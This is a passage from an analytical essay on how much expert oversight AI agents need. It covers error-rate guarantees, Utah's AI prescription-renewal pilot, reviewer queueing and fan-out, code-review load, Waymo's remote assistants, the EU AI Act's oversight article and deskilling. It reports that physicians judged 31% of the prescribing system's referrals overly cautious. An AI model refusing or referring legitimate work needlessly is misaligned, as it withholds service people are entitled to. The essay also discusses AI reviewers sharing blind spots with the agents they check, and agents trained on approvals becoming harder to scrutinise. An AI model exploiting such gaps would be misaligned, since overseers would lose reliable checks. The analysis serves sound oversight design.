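The guarantee applies to tasks like those in the pilot. Suppose a rule has a 1% error rate on leases, and the firm then takes on shipping contracts, where the rate is 30%. Once shipping contracts make up a fifth of the released summaries, the overall error rate is 6.8%. The pilot tasks also need to be independent of each other, because 59 contracts that one client wrote from the same template are closer to one test than to 59.

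Cho and Sun also assume that both models and the way they run stay fixed, so an update to either model ends the guarantee. The new version may well be better, but the clean evaluations were of the old one. Updating only the verifier can cause trouble, because the new model may give perfect scores more readily. Vendors have reason to keep changing their products, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that they may make significant changes after a customer has adopted a tool, without the scrutiny it first received.

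A firm can reduce the expert time spent on retesting by running the new version of the agent on the old pilot tasks and asking experts to grade only the answers that changed. This works only if nobody has used those tasks to tune the agent since.

Continued sampling gives some protection against changes in the tasks or the agent. If the firm releases 300 summaries a month and its lawyers check 30 of them at random, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month after the error rate jumps to 10%. Smaller changes are harder to notice, because the lawyers see at least one error in 60% of months at a 3% error rate and in 26% of months even at 1%. The firm should add up results over several months and decide in advance how many errors would make it return to full review. At 15 minutes each, these checks take 450 of the roughly 1,620 minutes that the releases save every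 month.

The experts also have to be right. In the contract example, lawyers catch two-thirds of the agent's errors during full review. If they did no better in the test, 59 clean evaluations would show only that the error rate was below 7.5%, and the firm would need 89 to show that it was below 5%. Cho and Sun used corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts and left out 377 questions whose answers they could not reliably determine, which a firm can't do as easily with ambiguous contracts.

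### Utah's staged release of prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let the health technology company Doctronic test a system that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system then either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

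- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can advance. This is sensible because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets show little about how the system handles antidepressants.

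Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Agreement was 97% when cases approved by either physician were counted. This figure is biased in the system's favor because the 91% already approved, where a second review could have lowered agreement, did not get one. Physicians also thought that 31% of the system's referrals were overly cautious.

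Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and they judged the information that the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask an important question. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must prove consistently safe in each phase before the next begins. The state has started an independent evaluation.

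Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so physicians were reviewing every renewal and the automation rate, as defined here, was zero. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing the broadcaster KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes. If these classes are the groups that each need 250 prescriptions, and only completed requests count, the first phase would take nearly three years at that pace, even if requests were spread evenly across the classes.

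The published results do not show whether the investment is worthwhile. The agreement requires monthly reports on renewals, agreement rates, complaints and harm to patients, but not on the minutes physicians spend on reviews.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes the programme's expansion to other companies. One of them, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medications. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the company's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Four disagreements in 250 would pass, and so would nine in 1,000. At 95% confidence, those results are consistent with true disagreement rates of up to about 3.6% and 1.6%, respectively.

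Targets this high may be hard to reach even for an excellent system. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation report that physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent physicians agree on 91% of cases, a system that always matched one of them would agree with the other only 91% of the time. A firm that sets an agreement target should first measure how often its experts agree with each other, and examine the disagreements to see which are real errors. Doctronic rates the risk of cases where its system and the physicians disagreed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the company rated none of the disagreements it reported in roughly the first three months above "minor-to-moderate risk".

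The state's newer agreements for systems that diagnose and treat patients also require the automated service to pause and return to full physician review after a critical system failure or severe harm to a patient.

### Feedback that improves the agent

Expert evaluations can also show developers how to improve the agent. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious.

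Testing an agent before release can be a very productive use of expert time, because one correction applies to every later task. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour writing instructions on how to find renewal dates, and these prevent one wrong summary per hundred. Over 1,000 contracts, this adds ten correct summaries, each taking 6 minutes of her time, compared with 25 minutes under escalation. Over 10,000 contracts, it adds 100, each taking 36 seconds.

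The agent needs a new test after tuning. If developers adjust it until it gets the 59 pilot contracts right, they have shown only that it can handle those 59. Making a cautious system refer fewer cases may also eliminate some referrals that physicians thought were justified, along with the needless ones. The firm should therefore keep some graded tasks away from the developers, or budget for new evaluations after each round of tuning.

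## How many tasks one expert can oversee

Tuning the agent takes a fixed amount of expert time, however many contracts arrive later. Review and escalation take expert time for every new batch, so how much a firm has to hire as its output grows depends on the expert minutes each task needs. In a 420-minute working day, a lawyer can summarise about 10 contracts alone, cover 70 by reviewing all of the agent's summaries, or cover 93 by handling only the cases it escalates. A firm with 1,000 contracts a day would need about 95 lawyers working alone, 14 reviewing or 11 handling escalations.

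If the number of contracts doubles, so do all three staffing figures. The agent lets each lawyer handle more contracts, but the firm must still hire in proportion to the number of contracts unless the minutes per contract keep falling. The figures are also too optimistic because they are based on a lawyer who is busy all day and always has the next contract ready.

### Fan-out and neglect time

Robotics researchers studied a similar problem when they wanted one person to operate several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time ($NT$) as how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a share $IT/(IT+NT)$ of the operator's time. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is the inverse:

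$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an agent works on a contract for 30 minutes and a lawyer then reviews its summary for 6 minutes, the lawyer can oversee six agents at once, a fan-out of 6, because the other five work while she reviews one agent's summary.

Fan-out can rise without the lawyer getting more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time. If the agent took 60 minutes per contract, the lawyer could supervise 11 agents instead of 6, but she would still review ten summaries an hour. A claim that one person can supervise 50 agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast the agents work.

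In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Eight participants, each with 18 robots available, raced to find ten targets for cash prizes. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for route-planning robots rose to 9.1. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the machine, so a ratio that works for simple leases may not work for shipping contracts.

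Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by timing how long a robot ran before it got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short, safe goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. A firm that estimates staffing from how long an agent can run unattended will probably make the same mistake.

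Interaction time per robot can also grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to decide which one needs attention and remember what it was doing. In one test, faster robots lowered the fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, and the estimated interaction time per robot fell by over a quarter. A lawyer who needs 6 minutes per summary when supervising one agent may therefore need longer when supervising six.

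Some neglect time is too short to use on another task. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes "micro-waits", brief and unpredictable pauses that leave the user idle while an agent works. For example, a lawyer can't do much with another contract in 90 seconds.

### When machines wait for people

The fan-out formula assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time machines spend waiting ($WT$):

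$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the contract agents wait an average of 4 minutes, the lawyer's fan-out falls from 6 to 4.

Twelve people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator.

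Even the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed within 30 seconds, had a 36% reduction. In another version, the software suggested ways to smooth out the schedule, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention.

Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. A late contract also usually does less harm than a drone that flies into danger. But office agents seem just as likely to wait unnoticed, since their questions can sit unread in a chat window.

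Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

### Why queues grow as experts approach full use

An expert who notices every request immediately still needs some slack. Suppose one lawyer handles all the referred contracts, which arrive at random and take her 15 minutes on average, though some take much longer. If she is busy for a share $\rho$ of the day, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait before she starts on a contract:

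$$W = 15 \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \text{ minutes}$$

| Share of the day she is busy | Contracts covered per day | Average wait for a referred contract |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47 | 15 minutes |
| 70% | 65 | 35 minutes |
| 80% | 75 | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 84 | 135 minutes |
| 95% | 89 | 285 minutes |

Increasing her workload from 80% to 90% of her available time lets her cover nine more contracts a day but more than doubles the average wait. At 95%, she has only 21 spare minutes a day, so a backlog from a few difficult contracts can take days to clear. At 100%, which is 93 contracts a day in the running example, the expected wait grows without limit. Contracts wait because arrival and review times vary. If a contract reached her exactly every 15 minutes and took exactly 15 minutes to review, she could work all day without a queue.

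Larger teams can run closer to capacity. One lawyer working alone who is busy 90% of the time keeps contracts waiting an average of 135 minutes. If two equally busy lawyers share one queue, the average wait is 64 minutes, and with ten it is 10 minutes. A growing firm can therefore hire a little more slowly than its output grows without making contracts wait longer. The saving is limited because nobody can be busy more than 100% of the time.

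*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the period in which someone can still undo the action. If a firm can recall a payment for one hour but the average wait is two hours, an objection will usually come too late. The firm can add reviewers, escalate fewer cases or prohibit that kind of payment. SARC requires the system to refuse the action if nobody can respond in time. The firm therefore has to consider its staffing when it chooses its escalation rule.

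Each referral also delays the others. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) accounts for this by adding a congestion cost that rises with the length of the queue. A doubtful clause worth referring on a quiet morning may not be worth it when twenty contracts are waiting. Similarly, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when agents share one person's attention, a question an agent could have answered itself may hold up one that only the person can answer.

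AI can even lengthen the queue while reducing the average time people spend on each task, as *Queue & AI* (2026) explains. For random arrivals at rate $\lambda$ and a handling time $S$, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Long tasks have a disproportionate effect on the average wait because it depends on the square of the time each task takes. Suppose a task arrives every 12.5 minutes on average and takes a lawyer exactly 10 minutes by hand. The average wait is 20 minutes. With AI, nine tasks in ten take her 3 minutes to check, but the tenth takes an hour because she has to repair errors. Her average time per task falls to 8.7 minutes, but the average wait rises to 48 minutes because other tasks wait behind the hour-long repairs.

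In the same model, the best response to a shortage of reviewers is to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and to spend less time even on the riskier ones. A firm with too few reviewers may therefore have no visible queue, even though it is checking drafts less thoroughly.

### Experts who handle only the exceptions

Firms were protecting their experts' time long before AI. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts from a model of such firms that the economist Luis Garicano built in 2000. In that model, workers solve the problems they know how to solve and take the rest to more knowledgeable "solvers", whose help takes time.

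The number of tasks one expert can cover, her span, then depends on how often others need help and how long it takes. If she has $T$ minutes, workers refer a share $q$ of tasks, and each referral takes $h$ minutes, her span is

$$n = \frac{T}{q\,h}$$

Under escalation, if the agent refers 30% of contracts to the expert and each referral takes her 15 minutes, she can cover $420/(0.30 \times 15)$, or about 93, contracts in a 420-minute day. If a better agent referred only 15% of contracts, she could cover about 187, provided each referral still took 15 minutes. But a better agent will probably stop referring the easier contracts first. If the remaining referrals take 30 minutes each, she can still cover only about 93.

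Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. The effects depend on what that level is:

- If the agents know about as much as the workers did, the best experts switch from helping people to helping agents. Some workers move up to solving problems. The least knowledgeable people lose out, because they compete with the agents for routine work and get help from less capable solvers.
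- If the agents know about as much as the solvers did, the least knowledgeable people can get help from AI, and some former solvers return to routine work. Both the least and the most knowledgeable people gain.

If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people tend to gain the most, but total output is lower than when AI can also do the work.

In both cases with autonomous agents, the best experts gain because they can apply their knowledge to more work. This result is theoretical and assumes that computing power is abundant compared with human time. The model also assumes that workers ask for help when they can't solve a problem. But the contract agent releases 105 wrong summaries without asking, and the span formula counts those as time saved.

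Another simplification is that the solver can do everything the worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people and machines each solve problems that the other can't. That seems closer to the trial in Pakistan, where the model outscored physicians overall but physicians did better in some cases.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They argue that computing power makes work cheaper to automate, while checking that work still takes human time. Human capacity to verify will therefore limit growth. They write the cost of verifying a task as

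$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is how long it takes for the result to show whether the work was right, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. If experts' wages rise faster than their experience, a better expert costs more per verification despite needing less time. Firms verify a task only when $c_H$ is below what they are willing to pay. As agents produce more, firms have to check samples instead of everything, and the share of work that people verify falls.

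The formula is assumed rather than measured, and it probably overstates the cost of checking some work. A lawyer can compare a renewal date with the contract today, even if the date won't matter for five years. Catalini and colleagues argue that the firm is also paying her to take responsibility until the outcome is known. That describes a venture capitalist's job well, but it fits checking a summary less well. They do accept that some difficult work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce.

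A stronger objection is that experts can check a sample. Showing that the error rate is low takes the same number of clean audits whether the firm releases 3,000 similar summaries a month or 300,000, so the expert time needed to measure it doesn't have to grow with output. But experts fix only the summaries they read, so more errors still reach clients as output grows. Expert checking is much more likely to be the bottleneck if the firm needs every summary to be right than if it only needs to know how many are wrong.

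AI might also take over the checking. Catalini and colleagues allow for this but warn that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10 summaries in 100 wrong. A reviewer that catches nine of them leaves one wrong summary, but if it misreads the same clauses as the agent and catches only four, it leaves six. A firm that had tested the reviewer only on other agents' mistakes could badly overestimate how safe the work was.

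There is a real risk that an AI reviewer will share blind spots with the agent it checks, but human reviewers may do worse. Anthropic's paid testers did worse than its automated classifier when it compared the two. Shared blind spots don't establish that a person has to do the checking, but they are a reason to test an AI reviewer on the mistakes its own agent makes.

### What happened to code review

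Software companies already have far more code to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging them into the product.

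Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In total, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The nature of the reviews also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
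| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with human comments still grew about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers. The company handled the rest with AI reviews and approvals without comment.

The company did not have to expand its reviewing staff as fast as its output grew, but it is less clear whether quality suffered. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He et al. reasonably treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that is hard to maintain. The earlier reviews may have been more thorough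 than necessary, or the problems may not have surfaced yet.

The data don't include the minutes reviewers spent, so nobody can calculate the expert time per change. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size and author. Reviewers may have had a backlog, or the AI-written changes may have been more complicated.

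Code review seems to have become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that review comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved across 224 organisations since early 2024. Longer changes could explain some of this fall, since a reviewer may have no more to say about a long change than a short one.

### From writing code to releasing it

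If people remain a bottleneck, AI should increase the amount of code written more than it increases the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With the full range of AI coding tools, developers saved 180% more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

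Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit can be. If $A$ is the AI's contribution and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1, then output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

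Doubling $A$ while $H$ stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%.

The study doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing code, so it can't show that hiring more reviewers would have produced more releases. Developers may also have put more into each release. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in the four marketplaces they examined, but that could reflect weak demand or difficulty getting noticed. A firm whose releases lag behind its coding should check whether finished changes are waiting for a reviewer before hiring more reviewers.

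### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo has people on duty to answer requests for information from its driverless taxis. These assistants don't drive the cars remotely, and Futurism quotes the company as saying that a car can reject their advice. According to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week.

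Waymo has one assistant on duty for about every 43 vehicles. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver has to be present for the whole ride, so Waymo needs far less assistant time per ride than an ordinary taxi company needs driver time.

The ratio of 43 is not a measured fan-out, though. The 3,000 vehicles include any that were parked or charging, so the ratio would be lower if it counted only cars on the road. But some assistants may have been idle, so each might have been able to help more cars. The ratio also counts only remote assistants, not the other workers who keep the cars running.

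How much help the cars need depends on how often they request it and how long each request takes. In February, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo and six other companies how often humans intervene. Waymo's staffing and ride figures come from a single date, so they can't show whether the company needs twice as many assistants to provide twice as many rides. Comparable figures from a year later would help answer that, especially if they included how long cars waited for a reply.

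## Rare failures, legal duties and expert skill

A firm might want to keep an expert even if staffing calculations and success rates suggest it needs few or none. The expert could prevent a disaster that comes up once in several thousand tasks, the law may require an overseer, or the firm may need someone who can do the work if the agent can't. Success per expert minute doesn't account for any of these reasons, though the firm can measure parts of each.

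### Why trials miss rare failures

Suppose one agent-written summary in 1,000 contains an error bad enough to lose the firm a major client, and expert review halves that rate. A trial with 1,000 contracts per arm would average one such failure without the expert and 0.5 with her. The agent-alone arm would have more failures in only 47% of trials. In the rest, the arms would tie or the expert would appear to make things worse.

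With $p_1 = 0.1\%$ and $p_2 = 0.05\%$, the number of contracts needed in each arm is about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A firm with 1,000 contracts a year would need 94 years to fill both arms of the trial. If the failures were ten times rarer and the expert still halved them, the trial would need about ten times as many contracts.

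Even very large trials can be too small to detect differences in outcomes this rare. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial with nearly 106,000 women, researchers also counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support might have prevented a third of these cancers or added nearly a fifth. Confirming a difference as small as the one observed would take nearly 600,000 women per arm. The trial did establish that these cancers had not become much more common with AI support, which may be all a hospital needs to know before adopting the system.

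### Planted failures, near misses and incident reviews

Evaluators can plant serious errors, as Anthropic did with its permission requests, instead of waiting for real ones. If a lawyer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Multiplying her catch rate by the agent's rate of serious failures estimates how many she prevents. If the agent makes one serious failure per 1,000 contracts, she would prevent about one per 2,000 contracts.

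The firm has to get the agent's failure rate from other sources, such as audits or the records of many firms. It can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. And a lawyer who sees a planted disastrous error every week may check more carefully than one who sees a real one every few years.

Near misses are events in which the agent was on course to cause serious harm and someone or something stopped it. They are more common than the harm itself, so a firm can learn from them sooner. A useful record includes what the agent was about to do, who noticed, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The last part is a judgement, since another safeguard might have caught the same error a minute later. It is better for someone other than the expert to make that judgement, because she benefits if she appears to have averted a catastrophe.

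The company's risk ratings in Utah's prescription pilot are close to a near-miss record, and early on they included no serious cases. But 600 renewals could pass without a serious danger even if the true rate were one in 200. If a physician watches 100 patients' conversations with a diagnostic agent and never has to step in, that shows only that the rate of dangerous conversations is probably below 3%.

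A near-miss record also leaves out whatever nobody noticed, so firms need to review the failures that do cause harm. The findings depend on how far back the investigators look. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining emergency pumps.

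Elish traces the accident back further than the operators' actions. Someone who reviewed only those actions would conclude that the operators caused it. Operators could not see the level of cooling water directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. After a test two days earlier, workers had left a valve closed that should have been open, and nothing in the control room showed its position. Filters had been clogging for weeks, but managers chose not to shut the reactor down. Those blockages were near misses, and acting on them might have prevented the accident.

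### An overseer as insurance

An overseer who rarely acts can be worth her wages in the way that fire insurance is worth its premium to someone whose house never burns down. If $p$ is the rate of serious failures, $d$ the share she prevents, $L$ the loss from each and $c$ her cost per task, she pays for herself on average when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Full review costs $12 per contract at $2 a minute. If one contract in 1,000 has a ruinous error and the lawyer catches half of these errors, review pays for itself when each one would cost the firm more than $24,000, even if her ordinary corrections are worth nothing. Yet she has a 61% chance of catching no ruinous errors in 1,000 contracts, so a manager who dismissed her after a year without such a catch would be relying on very weak evidence. A firm that couldn't survive the loss might sensibly pay more for review than it saves on average, as people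 do when they insure their homes.

This argument is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any safeguard. Also, unlike insurance, an overseer provides no protection if she has stopped paying attention. A firm that keeps an expert for this reason should therefore test how often she catches failures, and check whether a software rule could block the same actions for less money.

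### What Article 14 requires

For some systems, the law may settle whether to have an overseer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes special duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

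- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

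These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered from December 2027, but one that summarises commercial contracts probably wouldn't be covered at all.

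Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or review time. A firm could give its overseer training, a clear display and a stop button, and she might still miss most errors. Compliance is therefore not evidence that she improves results. Once a firm must have an overseer, though, comparing results with and without her matters less than comparing different ways of using her time.

### Whether required oversight works

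Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume people can do it, a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human overseer as a safeguard. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

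The first claim can be tested, and some results from AI agents support it. For example, Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. But such results depend on the design of the task and on who does it, so they don't establish that people would fail if they had better information, more time and something at stake.

The second claim is harder to test, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have bought the algorithm if it could not cite human oversight. The claim is plausible, since a promise of human review is easy to make and gives the agency an easy answer to critics.

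Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that where an official merely rubber-stamps a computer's score, British data protection law should treat the decision as fully automated and in practice prohibit it. That would give agencies a reason to make sure officials actually review the scores.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A regulator would need much the same evidence to enforce Prospect's rule, so the two positions are closer than they look. An agency could gather some of this evidence by planting errors for its officials to catch. If they approved nearly all of the errors, the agency would have trouble calling their review genuine.

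### Blame without control

Firms may also want an expert in the process so that someone is responsible if things go wrong. Elish argues that this can be unfair to the expert. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

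After Three Mile Island, early news reports mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed. Elish sees a similar risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and she faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter.

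A firm can measure how much control an overseer had, although whether she deserves blame is a moral and legal question. It can record what information was on her screen, how many seconds she had to act, and whether the stop button worked. If an agent sends payments within five seconds and an expert needs a minute to read one, putting her name on the approval form adds someone to blame without preventing bad payments. Such a role might even lower the firm's measured costs if its accounts leave out the harm to the overseer.

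### The case for someone who can refuse

There are still reasons to give a person real authority to refuse. An agent's instructions can't cover every situation, and someone who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can change the outcome. In HAS-Bench, explicit control was also the only channel that reliably prevented unauthorised actions on its own.

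Refusals have costs too, because an overseer will sometimes block an action that was fine. Let $a$ be the share of the agent's actions that are sound, $f$ the share of bad actions she stops and $b$ the share of sound ones she blocks. If a bad action causes a loss $L$ and a needless refusal a loss $K$, her authority is worth having when $(1-a)fL > abK$, or

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{K}{L}$$

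For an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, $a/(1-a)$ is 999. If stopping a sound action does as much harm as allowing a bad one, the overseer must be 999 times as likely to stop a bad action as a sound one, which is unrealistic. If allowing a bad action does 1,000 times as much harm, she only has to be about as likely to stop a bad action as a sound one. This is a good reason to give experts a veto over large payments, where a mistaken veto means a day's delay. It is a much weaker reason to let them switch off other safeguards, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

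Overseers must also be free in practice to refuse an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve, and that firms drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A firm can check whether overseers have this freedom by counting how many refusals managers later overturn and by seeing whether overseers who often refuse output get worse appraisals. If no refusals are on record, the agent could be excellent or overseers could be afraid to object, and planting failures in the output can help show which.

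### How overseeing agents may wear down skill

Even an expert with authority, time and good information has to know the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more people rely on agents, the less able they become to oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled, then leaves them the rare, difficult cases that require the most skill.

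Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals could, without anyone intending it, make agents more confident and their plans easier to skim. Users would then check carefully even less often. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not observed the whole loop in a deployed system.

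Their proposed remedies include:

- having experts write down their own view before they see the agent's;
- asking at important moments what evidence would change their minds;
- grouping related actions so that experts can review them together;
- enforced breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work;
- regular practice at the underlying task without AI;
- planted errors, with a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them.

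They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may change their behaviour to suit the measure, for instance by leaving a document open longer.

Most of these remedies take experts' time, and some may not improve results. In the trial of an AI teammate for diagnosis, clinicians who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first. Giving their own assessment first could still preserve clinicians' skill over the years, but the trial didn't test this.

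Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) puts 1,420 of its workplace risk scenarios, or 17%, in a category where workers stop questioning or independently judging what an agent produces, but a count of scenarios can't show how often this happens at work.

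### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

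The 19 endoscopists had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After they had it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

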